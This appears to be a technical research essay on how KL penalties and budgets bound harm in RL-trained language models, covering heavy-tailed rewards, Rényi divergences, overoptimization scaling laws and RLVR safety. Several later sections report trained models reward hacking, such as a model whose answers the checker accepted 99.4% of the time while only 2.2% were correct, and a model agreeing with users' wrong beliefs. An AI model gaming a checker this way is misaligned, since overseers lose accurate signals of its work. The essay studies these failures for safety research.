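These measurements are reassuring about two reward models, but they are much weaker evidence about harm. A reward model's score measures how much people would like a text, while severity depends on what happens after someone acts on it. A short text can have consequences of almost any size. Kwa and colleagues note that financial returns are heavy-tailed, and they expect heavy-tailed errors to be more likely in future rewards based on real-world outcomes.

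Even direct measurements of severity would not establish that its tail is light. Suppose severity is exponential for all but one in a billion of the base's outputs, and Pareto for the rest. A sample of 16,000 would almost certainly contain none of the Pareto outcomes, so it would look light-tailed. Yet a distribution with infinite expected harm could lie within 0.21 nats of this base. Designers need some other reason to believe the tail is light, such as a physical limit on the damage.

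One objection is that outcomes extreme enough to dominate an average should be easy to notice. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the blog post that preceded the paper, argued that training has to encounter high-reward outputs before it can reinforce them, so developers could catch them as outliers. The criticism was accepted, and the post's description of detecting such a system was changed from "impossible" to "difficult". The remaining concern in the reply was that future training methods may optimize better and be harder for people to inspect. The objection is weaker for harms that the reward does not measure, since a disastrous output with an ordinary reward would not stand out in the reward logs.

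### Limiting severity

A maximum severity restores a finite bound, because heavy tails require arbitrarily large values. Some situations set a maximum, such as when a trading firm can lose only the money in its account. The resulting bound can still be very high. If the Pareto severity cannot exceed a million, 1 nat of KL divergence can raise expected harm from 2 to about 43,000. With a maximum of ten million, it can raise expected harm to about 359,000. The worst case grows almost in proportion to the maximum, even though the base mean hardly changes.

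Developers can also clip the reward, as is common in training on Atari games. This removes the incentive to seek extreme scores, but it does not limit the harm an output can do. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can also distort the objective. For example, if a stock-trading system's reward is clipped at some level of profit or loss, all losses beyond that level receive the same reward, so the system has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming an enormous one.

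The blog post also recommends capping the density ratio at C. As with quantilizers, this limits expected harm to C times the base mean, however heavy the tail. Under the Pareto base, best-of-16 therefore has an expected harm of at most 32, which is 16 times the base mean. Even if it always chose the most harmful of its 16 draws, its expected harm would be only 7.1. Its KL divergence of 1.84 nats alone would give no bound on expected harm.

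### Replacing KL with a Rényi divergence

A Rényi cap is a less drastic remedy. It makes large density ratios rarer, which is also why it helps with rare events. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proves a guarantee for sub-Weibull rewards, whose tails fall at least as fast as e^(−(t/K)^θ) for some scale K. Sub-Weibull rewards include heavy-tailed ones with θ below 1.

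The proof replaces the L ln L in KL divergence with L·(ln(L + A))^(1/θ), where A is a constant. When θ is 1/2, for example, this squares the logarithm, so a large density ratio contributes more. The change matches the tail: a severity with base probability p is about (ln(1/p))^(1/θ), and controlling its mean takes control of that power of the log-ratio. A Rényi divergence of any order above 1 provides it. The resulting bound is

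E_π[r] − E_π0[r] ≤ C·( 2^(1/θ) · (D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2 )

where C measures the scale of the reward's deviations from its base mean and c depends only on α and θ. Applied to harm, it rules out unlimited expected harm at any fixed Rényi budget. It is not precise, though. For θ = 1/2 and α = 2, the right-hand side is at least 8.9C even when π equals the base and the true difference is zero. The bound therefore cannot show that a small divergence leaves expected harm almost unchanged.

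The paper also compares KL and Rényi penalties in training. The experimenters trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on rewards from a small reward model and scored its outputs with a stronger one. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each training reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of outputs but greatly exaggerates extreme scores. Under a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising while the score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score rose and usually levelled off.

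In a second test, a model could attack a reward model directly with strings of tokens, including nonsensical ones. As in the first test, roughly, an independent reward model's score rose and then fell as the attacked reward model's score increased under a KL penalty. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, the two scores tended to rise together.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because all runs used the same penalty coefficient. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the penalty in the Rényi runs was stricter as well as differently shaped. The judges were reward models, so the results concern text quality rather than the severity of harm.

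Pareto severities have heavier tails than any sub-Weibull distribution, so this theorem doesn't cover them. The Rényi inequality from the previous section does, if we set g to ln h:

E_π[h] ≤ e^((α−1)D_α/α) · ( E_π0[h^(α/(α−1))] )^((α−1)/α)

Under the condition given by Birrell and colleagues, equality holds here exactly when the density ratio is proportional to h^(1/(α−1)). The bound requires only that h have a finite moment of order α/(α−1). For the Pareto base, moments are finite below order 2, so α must exceed 2. A cap of 1 nat on the order-4 divergence then keeps expected harm below 4.9, while the same cap on KL divergence leaves it unbounded.

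Any proof would need α to exceed 2, not just this one. Birghila and colleagues show that under a Rényi cap, the exponent of a Pareto tail can fall to (α−1)/α times its base value. A 1/t² tail can therefore become proportional to 1/t at order 2, which makes the mean infinite, but only to 1/t^1.5 at order 4, which keeps it finite. Designers who use a Rényi cap need to know roughly how heavy the base's tail is before choosing the order.

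The most severe outcomes can still become much worse under such a cap. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) studies the average loss in the worst fraction of cases as that fraction shrinks. For heavy-tailed losses and divergences that grow like a power of the density ratio, including chi-squared, the highest average the cap allows grows at least as fast as the base distribution's average raised to some power above 1. Deo proposes divergences that grow faster than any power, which exclude distributions with heavier tails than the base. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for learning with a slightly wrong reward model and light-tailed noise, and leaves the heavy-tailed case to future work.

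## Is the KL-regularized optimum safer than an arbitrary choice with the same divergence?

A KL budget allows many distributions. If designers subtract a KL penalty from the reward and training finds the exact maximum, the result is a single distribution determined by the base, the reward and the size of the penalty. Designers can then calculate its harm instead of bounding it. For most rewards, that harm is far below the worst case at the same divergence, but for some rewards it equals the worst case.

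### The optimum and its harm ratio

For any distribution μ over outputs, the training objective is

J(μ) = E_μ[r] − β KL(μ‖π0)

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Now tilt the base by the reward:

π*(x) = π0(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = E_π0[e^(r/β)]

This is the tilt behind the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, with reward in place of harm and 1/β in place of s. The same algebra gives

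J(μ) = β ln Z − β KL(μ‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on μ. The second is zero at μ = π* and negative for every other μ, so π* is the only optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof, though its β is the reciprocal of the one used here.

It is convenient to write λ for 1/β, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* interprets as optimization pressure. A weaker penalty means a larger λ. Adding up π* over the harmful outputs gives the exact factor by which training changes the probability of harm:

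π*(H)/p = E_π0[e^(λr) | H] / E_π0[e^(λr)]

The numerator is the average weight e^(λr) among the base's harmful outputs, and the denominator is the average among all its outputs. Harm becomes more likely if the first average is larger than the second, and less likely if it is smaller. The KL divergence doesn't appear in the formula.

If the highest and lowest rewards differ by R, no output's weight can exceed the average by more than a factor of e^(λR). Therefore

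π*(H) ≤ e^(R/β) p

This is a density-ratio cap with C = e^(R/β), so the bound is proportional to p. It is informative (below 1) only while R/β is below ln(1/p), which is 13.8 for a one-in-a-million harm and 20.7 for a one-in-a-billion harm. Making harm a thousand times rarer under the base therefore raises this limit by only 6.9.

### A comparison at 1 nat

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and 10% of the base's outputs are correct. The tilt multiplies the probability of every correct output by one factor and that of every incorrect output by another. At a divergence of 1 nat, these factors are 6.9 and 0.35, and the success rate rises to 68.9%, the exact maximum found earlier for an event with a base probability of 10%. The ratio of the factors is e^λ, or about 20, so λ is 2.99 and β is 0.334.

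Whatever the harm event is, its probability can only change by a weighted average of those two factors. For a harm with a base rate of one in a million:

| Distribution with a divergence of 1 nat | Harm becomes | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum, no harmful outputs earn reward | 0.35 times as likely | 0.35 in a million |
| Optimum, harm and reward independent | equally likely | 1 in a million |
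| Optimum, half of harmful outputs earn reward | 3.6 times as likely | 3.6 in a million |
| Optimum, all harmful outputs earn reward | 6.9 times as likely | 6.9 in a million |
| Worst distribution | 95,000 times as likely | 9.5% |

Even the least favourable version of the optimum is almost 14,000 times less harmful than the worst distribution at the same divergence. Increasing the pressure λ wouldn't change this much, because the optimum approaches the base distribution conditioned on earning the reward, which makes rewarded outputs at most ten times as likely. A yes/no reward that many ordinary outputs earn is therefore a safe target for an exact optimizer at any pressure, provided harm is rare among the outputs that earn it.

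The trading system from the first section is also an optimum, since exact training would produce its probabilities with β = 1 and rewards of 0 for the cautious trade, 1.39 for the bold trade and 2.20 for the crash. The reward range gives a cap of e^2.20 = 9, so the crash probability is at most 18%. The actual probability is 9%, because the average weight in the denominator is 2 rather than 1.

### The covariance rule

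The harm ratio compares the optimum with the base. It is also useful to know how harm changes as designers gradually weaken the penalty. Write π_λ for the optimum at pressure λ. Differentiating the tilt gives

dπ_λ(x)/dλ = π_λ(x) · (r(x) − E_πλ[r])

Outputs that score above the current average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Multiplying by the severity h(x) and adding up gives

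d E_πλ[h] / dλ = Cov_πλ(h, r)

Expected harm therefore rises with pressure when the covariance of harm and reward is positive, and falls when it is negative. For a harm event, the rule implies that ln q grows at a rate equal to the average reward of harmful outputs minus the average reward of all outputs. That difference can't exceed R, which again gives the cap of e^(λR).

In the trading system, expected harm is 2.28 under the base and initially rises with λ at a rate equal to the covariance, 3.8. If that rate stayed constant, expected harm would be about 6.1 at λ = 1. It reaches 9.56 instead, because the covariance grows to 11.2 as the crash becomes more probable.

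Because the covariance is taken under the current distribution, its sign can change as λ increases. Suppose 10% of the base's outputs are harmless and earn a reward of 1. One output in a million is harmful, and 99% of the harmful outputs earn a reward of 0, while the other 1% earn a reward of 2. At λ = 1.5, training has made harm about 12% less likely. Harm returns to its base rate by λ = 2.2, then becomes 14 times as likely as under the base at λ = 5 and about 2,200 times as likely at λ = 10, where the divergence is only 2.3 nats. A designer who measured the covariance on samples from the base would find it negative, and one who tested a lightly trained model would find that harm had become less likely.

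*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves a result about the favourable part of such a curve and calls it Goldilocks' law. The proof uses a proxy reward equal to a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus independent noise. Averaged over the noise, the true value initially rises with λ, and its rate of increase at λ = 0 is proportional to its variance across the options. Slight pressure therefore helps even if the proxy carries very little information about what the designers want. The paper also gives conditions under which maximizing a fixed proxy without restraint leads to catastrophe, so the safe amount of pressure lies between zero and unrestrained maximization.

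A more general version of the covariance rule comes from evolutionary biology. The biologist George Price published an equation in 1970 for how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for a single training update. Let ω be an output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. For any trait that depends only on the output,

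change in the trait's average = Cov(ω, trait)

with the covariance taken over the old model's outputs. This holds for every update, optimal or not. For a small increase in λ along the path of exact optima, ω is 1 plus the increase times (r − E[r]), which turns Price's equation into the covariance rule for reward.

The equation explains how training can make unrewarded behaviour more common. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, five of nine runs ended with the model following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were none, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end. The example question has four options, so a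 suggestion has to be right more than a quarter of the time to beat a random guess. The sum of the covariances over all updates matched the measured change in suggestion-following to within 0.016, averaged over the runs in each condition.

Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that their equation accounts for changes but doesn't forecast them, since computing ω requires the updated model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework meant to identify which training pressures make a trait more common. In the exact-optimum case, the covariance rule allows forecasts because the reward and the base determine the whole path. But forecasting a rare harm requires knowing the rewards of harmful outputs that the base hardly ever produces.

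### Rewards for which the optimum is the worst case

If only harmful outputs earn reward, so that r is 1 on the harm event and 0 elsewhere, the optimum reaches the binary KL bound, as it did for a yes/no severity. For a one-in-a-million harm, λ = 11.6 gives a divergence of 1 nat and a 9.5% probability of harm.

More generally, every distribution π that gives positive probability to each of the base's outputs is the optimum for some reward, namely r = β ln(π/π0). Knowing that a system is a KL-regularized optimum therefore rules out none of these distributions unless we also know something about the reward. In the comparison at 1 nat, we also knew that one in ten of the base's outputs earned a reward of 1 and the rest 0. This fixed λ at 2.99 and meant that the reward could not favour the harmful outputs over all others.

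Dandapanthula and colleagues study this failure with an automated judge that supplies the reward. In their simplest model, the base produces bad outputs with total probability ε, and the judge mistakenly scores them higher than good ones by a margin γ. The optimum produces bad outputs with probability

ε e^(λγ) / (1 − ε + ε e^(λγ))

which passes one half when λγ reaches ln((1−ε)/ε). The judge looks accurate on the base's outputs. If the true scores are 0 for good outputs and −1 for bad ones, its mean squared error is ε(1+γ)², or four in a million when ε is one in a million and γ is 1. Yet at λ = 11.6, exact training against that judge produces a bad output almost one time in ten.

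They also calculated the optimum for a real language model. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after the user said they believed a wrong answer. They restricted the model to two answers, the correct one and the user's, so they could compute the tilt exactly from its probabilities. Before the tilt, the model was wrong 3.1% of the time. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and at λ = 4 the tilt raised the error rate to 37.7%. By the data processing inequality, that change requires an average divergence of at least 0.67 nats per question, so a budget of ordinary size would have allowed it.

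Correcting the reward removed the problem without any change in λ. The researchers replaced the judge's scores with true ones for the answers they had labelled. When they labelled 256 answers sampled from the base model, the error rate stayed above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct and the judge's scores did little damage on them. When they instead sampled 256 answers from a distribution that favours answers that could become likely after training, the error rate fell to 2.1%, below the base model's.

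When a harm can be scored, designers can also subtract a penalty c from the reward of every harmful output, much as Soubki and colleagues suggest for unwanted traits. This multiplies the odds of harm under the optimum by e^(−c/β). With β = 0.334 and c = 1, the odds fall about twentyfold. The penalty doesn't help with harms that nobody has thought of, which were the original reason for a KL budget.

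### Fixing the penalty or fixing the budget

Mroueh sets two versions of the training problem side by side. One fixes the penalty β, and the other maximizes reward within a fixed budget B. Both have tilts as their solutions. In the second, λ takes whatever value makes the divergence equal to B. Differentiating KL(π_λ‖π0) = λE_πλ[r] − ln Z gives

d KL(π_λ‖π0) / dλ = λ Var_πλ(r)

so the divergence rises steadily with λ, and each attainable budget corresponds to one λ. For one known reward, the choice between penalty and budget is therefore mostly a matter of convenience.

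A fixed penalty also implies a budget. A quantity with range R has a variance of at most R²/4. Integrating the derivative from 0 to λ then gives

KL(π*‖π0) ≤ R²/(8β²)

Dandapanthula and colleagues use the same kind of variance integral to compare the optima for two different rewards. In the 1-nat example, where R is 1, this bound is 1.12 nats, close to the true value of 1 nat. But converting the penalty into a budget loses much of the guarantee. A budget of 1.12 nats allows the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to reach 10.5%, while the cap of e^(R/β) limits it to 20 in a million.

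The two versions differ when the reward changes. In the next table, the share of the base's outputs that earn a reward of 1 shrinks from row to row, but it always includes all the harmful outputs. The harm has a base rate of one in a million, which is also the rewarded share in the last row, so only harmful outputs earn reward there.

| Share of base outputs earning reward | λ when B = 1 nat | Harm multiplied by | KL when λ = 2.99 | Harm multiplied by |
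|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.99 | 6.9 | 1 nat | 6.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.01 | 36 | 0.33 nats | 17 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.65 | 221 | 0.040 nats | 19.6 |
| 1 in a million | 11.6 | 95,000 | 0.00004 nats | 20 |

With a fixed KL budget, λ grows until the optimum uses the whole budget. If the penalty is fixed instead, the optimum moves away from the base only while the gain in expected reward exceeds the added penalty, so it hardly moves when reward is very rare.

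Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, prove a bound for this case. If rewards lie between 0 and R, and the base earns a positive reward with probability s, the total variation distance between the optimum and the base is at most

(e^(R/β) − 1) s

The weight e^(r/β) is 1 for every unrewarded output and at most e^(R/β) for the rest, while Z is at least 1. The probability of any event can therefore rise by at most (e^(R/β) − 1) times the base probability of the rewarded outputs in that event, which is at most s. For a harm event, replacing s with the base probability of outputs that are both harmful and rewarded gives a tighter limit.

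Zeng and colleagues see the bound as a problem because they train models on long chains of reasoning, where the base model succeeds so rarely that KL-regularized training hardly changes it. The same resistance to change is useful for preventing harm. If R/β = 2.99 and the base model has a one-in-a-million chance of earning reward, no event's probability can rise by more than 19 in a million. But if 10% of the base model's outputs earn reward, the bound on the total variation distance exceeds 1, the largest value that distance can take, so it guarantees nothing.

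The reward's scale also affects the optimum for a fixed β but not for a fixed budget, because multiplying every reward by 1,000 then shrinks λ by the same factor. Suppose the reward is 0.001 on a one-in-a-million harm and 0 elsewhere, perhaps because of a tiny flaw in a reward model. With β = 0.334, the flaw makes harm only 0.3% more likely. With a budget of 1 nat, the optimizer uses the entire budget on the flaw, which raises the probability of harm to 9.5% and the average reward by less than 0.0001.

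However, the protection a penalty gives depends on how large β is relative to the range of the reward. If scores span 5 points and β is 0.1, then R/β is 50 and the cap on the density ratio is about 5 × 10^21. Many reward models have no built-in maximum because, as Mroueh points out, their last step is usually a linear layer, whose output can in principle take any value. A designer who wants to rely on the cap has to clip the reward or have another reason to believe its range is limited.

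A budget can also exceed the divergence needed to maximize average reward. Suppose half of the base's outputs earn the maximum reward of 1 and the budget is 1 nat. Conditioning on that reward achieves the highest possible average and uses ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Every other distribution over the rewarded half that stays within the budget has the same average reward, including harmful ones. If a one-in-a-million harm lies in that half, conditioning alone raises its probability to two in a million, but using the remaining 0.31 nats can raise it to 3.5%. Any positive KL penalty avoids this, because the penalized objective has only one optimum.

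### When there is no optimum

The tilt exists only if Z is finite. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume a finite set of outputs, such as all texts up to some length, which guarantees that Z is finite. With infinitely many outputs and an unbounded reward, whether Z is finite depends on the reward's tail.

Suppose the reward is exponentially distributed with mean 1 under the base, like the severity in the previous section, so that Z is finite only for λ below 1. If β is at most 1, the penalty is too weak to bound the objective, so no distribution maximizes it. A finite divergence budget still has an optimum, because the tilt's divergence takes every positive value as λ increases from 0 toward 1.

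With a slightly thinner tail, this can fail too. Suppose the reward has a density proportional to e^(−r)/r³ for r above 1. Z is finite at λ = 1 but infinite for any larger λ, so the tilt's divergence can't exceed 0.48 nats. With a budget of 1 nat, a system can bring its average reward arbitrarily close to 2.52 but never reach it. It gets closer by moving a smaller and smaller probability to higher and higher rewards.

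For a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite for every λ above zero, so no optimum exists under either a KL penalty or a KL budget. Kwa and colleagues proved that the average reward can be made arbitrarily large within any positive budget.

Restricting the outputs to a finite set makes the tilted distribution well defined again, but it doesn't necessarily restore the protection against harm. Suppose the reward follows the Pareto distribution from the previous section, clipped at a million. With β = 1, the optimum consists almost entirely of outputs with the maximum reward. Those outputs have a total base probability of 10^−12, so the optimum's divergence is 27.6 nats, and its safety depends almost entirely on whether they are harmful.

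### Systems that are nearly optimal

Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so it matters how harmful a nearly optimal system can be. Call the shortfall J(π*) − J(μ) the regret of a system μ. The formula for J(μ) at the start of this section gives it directly:

regret = β KL(μ‖π*)

Small regret therefore means a small divergence from the optimum π*. Regret/β acts as a KL budget relative to π*, so the binary KL again gives the largest probability of harm, with π*(H) in place of p.

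In the 1-nat example, a regret of 0.01 corresponds to a divergence of 0.030 nats from the optimum. If all harmful outputs earn reward, the optimum's probability of harm, π*(H), is 6.9 in a million, but a policy 0.030 nats away can produce harm 0.53% of the time, almost 800 times as often. If no harmful outputs earn reward, the limit is still 0.36%. The harm ratio keeps the exact optimum safe, but the limit for policies near it again depends on the rarity of harm only through its logarithm.

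Requiring the system to also stay within 1 nat of the original base doesn't help. A system that meets this requirement and succeeds 67.9% of the time instead of 68.9% can still have a harm probability of 0.53%. In a test of a few hundred outputs, that one-percentage-point difference would be smaller than the sampling error.

Suppose instead that the designers want a guarantee that the rate of harm stays below 10 in a million, when the optimum's rate is 6.9 in a million. The regret would have to be below about 0.0000002. Measuring an average reward with a standard error that small would take around five trillion outputs. In practice, then, evidence that a system's reward is close to optimal can't show that its rate of harm is close to the optimum's.

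A small error in the reward is much less dangerous, provided that it is small for every output. If two rewards never differ by more than δ, an output's probability under one optimum is at most e^(2δ/β) times its probability under the other. With δ = 0.01 and β = 0.334, harm changes by at most about 6%. The exact optimum for a slightly wrong reward is therefore almost as safe as the optimum for the right reward. A system that falls short of the right optimum by 0.01, however, can be hundreds of times more harmful, since the same shortfall can come from a mild loss of performance spread over all outputs or from a rare but disastrous behavior.

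## Do trained systems come near the worst case?

In the 1-nat example, a one-in-a-million harm stays below 7 in a million at the exact optimum but can reach 9.5% in the worst distribution. Real training matches neither calculation exactly, because it stops early, uses one set of weights for every prompt, and learns only from the outputs it samples. Researchers have measured its effect on outcomes common enough to count, such as the average quality of replies or the share of wrong answers that an automatic checker accepts. On these measures, some trained systems stayed close to their base, while at least one came about as close to the worst case as possible.

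### True reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as the true reward. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's preferences, then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the gold score first rose and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants that differ between the two methods, the curves that fitted best were

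- best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still held when they extended n to 60,000 (about 10 nats). According to their formulas, the gold score returns to its starting level when the KL divergence is 4 times its value at the score's peak for best-of-n, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

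Gao and colleagues scaled the gold score to have a mean of 0 under the starting model and a variance of 1. If the score were also normally distributed, the worst distribution would lower the mean score by √(2·KL), or 1.4 at 1 nat, with no initial rise. Systems that improve before they decline are therefore far from the worst case, at least in average reward and up to the peak.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the two. They point out that a model can use up KL by changing in ways that don't affect the reward, while a well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially within a small budget. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Its effect was like that of stopping training early, though they suspected this result was sensitive to training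 settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula.

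Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much KL divergence is worth using when the proxy comes from M preference comparisons. In their model, true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and a fraction a of all responses are suitable answers to a given prompt. With a budget of B nats, the gain in true reward is at most

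σ √( 2 min{ B, ln(1 + 2aM) } )

The B part follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For the other part, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data provide no information about the rest. The gain therefore can't exceed the gain from always picking the best compared response that suits the prompt. The expected maximum of N normal rewards is at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above their mean.

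With 300,000 comparisons and a = 0.001, the limit from the data is 6.4 nats. A larger budget can't increase the achievable gain in this model, but it raises the worst-case probability of harm. Even 6.4 nats would allow the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to rise to 51%.

To test how peak gold reward depends on M, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They selected among up to 8,192 replies per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.0 nats for best-of-n. For the smallest proxy, the peak grew with M, and √(ln M) fit the growth with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for ln M and 0.803 for √M. The theory explains why gains stop but not why true reward falls, because it assumes the proxy is the exact expected reward given the data. Optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the average true reward. A fall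 requires a proxy that overrates some of the outputs it favours.

### Safety after training on verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derived a limit on how much such training can change a model's safety. For one prompt, let s be the probability that an output is safe, g the probability that it succeeds, and w = e^(g/β) its weight in the KL-regularized optimum. Their theorem bounds the change in average safety by

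|Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

with both averages under the base. The change is in fact exactly Cov(s, w)/E[w], by the same calculation that gave the harm ratio in the previous section.

Cho and colleagues conclude that safety doesn't change at all, but they assume that success and safety are statistically independent under the base. The assumption is plausible for a harmful request when the reward is for mathematics, because every reply gets zero reward, and a constant reward is independent of safety. But training usually computes both the reward and the KL penalty on mathematics problems only, so the optimum for those problems doesn't determine how the model answers harmful requests. That depends on how the network generalizes.

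If independence fails, they fall back on a worst-case limit of √(χ²). This omits the factor √(p(1−p)) in the chi-squared bound given earlier, which makes the limit much looser for rare harms. For best-of-16, √(χ²) is 2.7, which is no constraint because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the bound with the factor keeps the probability of a one-in-a-million harm below 0.27%.

The experiments used five sets of harmful prompts, 1,418 in total, to compare models before and after training. A classifier judged whether each reply was harmful. The table shows some results for the largest set (1,000 prompts). Its last column gives the binary KL between the rates of harmful replies before and after training. By the data processing inequality, this is the smallest average divergence on those prompts that could produce the change.

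| Base model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after | Least KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% | 0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% | 0.123 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% | 0.522 |

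Averaged across all models and prompt sets, the harmful rate fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.7 after training to imitate worked solutions. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR preserves safety. But on the largest prompt set, the rate rose for four of the six RLVR models. The two for which it fell both started from the mathematics model that was already answering most requests harmfully. The safest base model's rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after RLVR, an increase of about four standard errors.

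The changes in OpenThinker and the mathematics model require almost the same minimum KL divergence, yet one model became much more harmful and the other much less harmful. The researchers also did not match the models for KL divergence, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of RLVR from the effect of the amount of change. The KL penalty was very weak, with β = 0.001 for their 32B model. For a reward between 0 and 1, that makes the density-ratio cap e^(R/β) equal to e^1000.

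### A checker that accepts wrong answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, bounded the probability of a hack, by which they mean a wrong answer that the checker accepts. They consider training that follows the exact gradient of reward minus β times KL. This objective never decreases along the path, so any increase in the penalty needs at least an equal increase in reward. If the base's answers pass with probability s and training starts at the base, then at every point

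KL(π‖π0) ≤ (1 − s)/β

Moya and colleagues then apply Pinsker's inequality to bound the hack rate. This bound holds even if training doesn't reach the optimum, unlike those in the previous section, but it is much weaker. In the 1-nat example, with s = 0.1 and β = 0.334, the KL limit is 2.7 nats and Pinsker's bound exceeds 100%. For a one-in-a-million hack, using the exact binary KL instead gives a bound of 23%, compared with at most 6.9 in a million at the optimum.

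Moya and colleagues note that the penalty limits the size of a change but not its direction, and that it guarantees a low hack rate only if the base model's hack rate and the KL limit are both small. They tested the direction of change with Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model that had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong, so copying the hint produced a hack. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers, then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt.

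After 20 rounds, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. If the fine-tuned model had reproduced its training mixture, these figures show how close the final model came to the worst case:

| Distribution | Hacks | Correct answers | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned base | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Exact optimum with the same acceptance | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.48 |
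| Trained model | 97.2% | 2.2% | at least 1.06 |
| Most hacks possible at 1.06 nats | 97.4% | 1.1% | 1.06 |

The trained model's true divergence may be higher than 1.06 nats, but the hack rate can't exceed 100% under any budget, so the model was close to the limit either way. Hacks earned no more reward than correct answers. The hint probably made hacks easier to learn, and training then reinforced whatever the model produced most. A tight budget would have helped against common hacks like these, because with only 0.48 nats the model can't reach 99.4% acceptance unless hacks and correct answers keep their original proportions.

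No one could have detected the failure from the reward record. Swapping the labels "hack" and "correct" on every accepted answer changes none of the checker's verdicts, so training would proceed identically. Moya and colleagues use this to prove that no monitor limited to the training record can reliably tell which accepted answers are hacks. They instead audit some of the accepted answers and add a correction that pushes the model away from the hacks they find. When they audited a quarter of accepted answers, the model reached 95.2% correctness. The correction works when audits find hacks, but audits of that size would seldom find any if hacks were one in a million.

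### Why equally rewarded answers don't keep their proportions

*Wrong the Same Way* tests how ordinary training differs from the exact optimum, which keeps the base's ratio of hacks to correct answers on each prompt. A transformer with 101,706 parameters learned 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The answers were two-digit strings, so the researchers could compute the probability of every possible answer at every step. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct product and one wrong string. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong string but kept the total number of accepted wrong answers fixed.

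Among accepted answers, the average share of hacks started at about 12.8%. After training it was:

| Training method | Each wrong string accepted on one problem | One wrong string accepted on all 64 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Exact gradients, Adam optimizer | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| Sampled answers, GRPO | about 2.5% | about 79% |
| Exact gradients, plain gradient descent | 5.1% | 100% |

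This happens because all the problems share one set of weights. Training on a problem where a wrong answer passes raises that answer's probability on the other problems, and training on one where it fails lowers it. The size of the effect on another problem depends on how likely the model is to give the answer on the training problem and how similar the two problems' gradients are. When all gradients align, the answer becomes more likely if the weighted share of problems where it passes exceeds the model's current pass rate. A wrong answer therefore tends to spread if it passes on almost every problem and to disappear if it passes on only one.

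One experiment tested this explanation by giving each problem its own copy of the network. The change in hack share no longer depended on how many problems shared the wrong string. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong string, the hack share fell by 9 percentage points instead of rising. The proportions still changed because, even without a shared network, ordinary gradient training favours whichever of two equally rewarded answers is already more likely.

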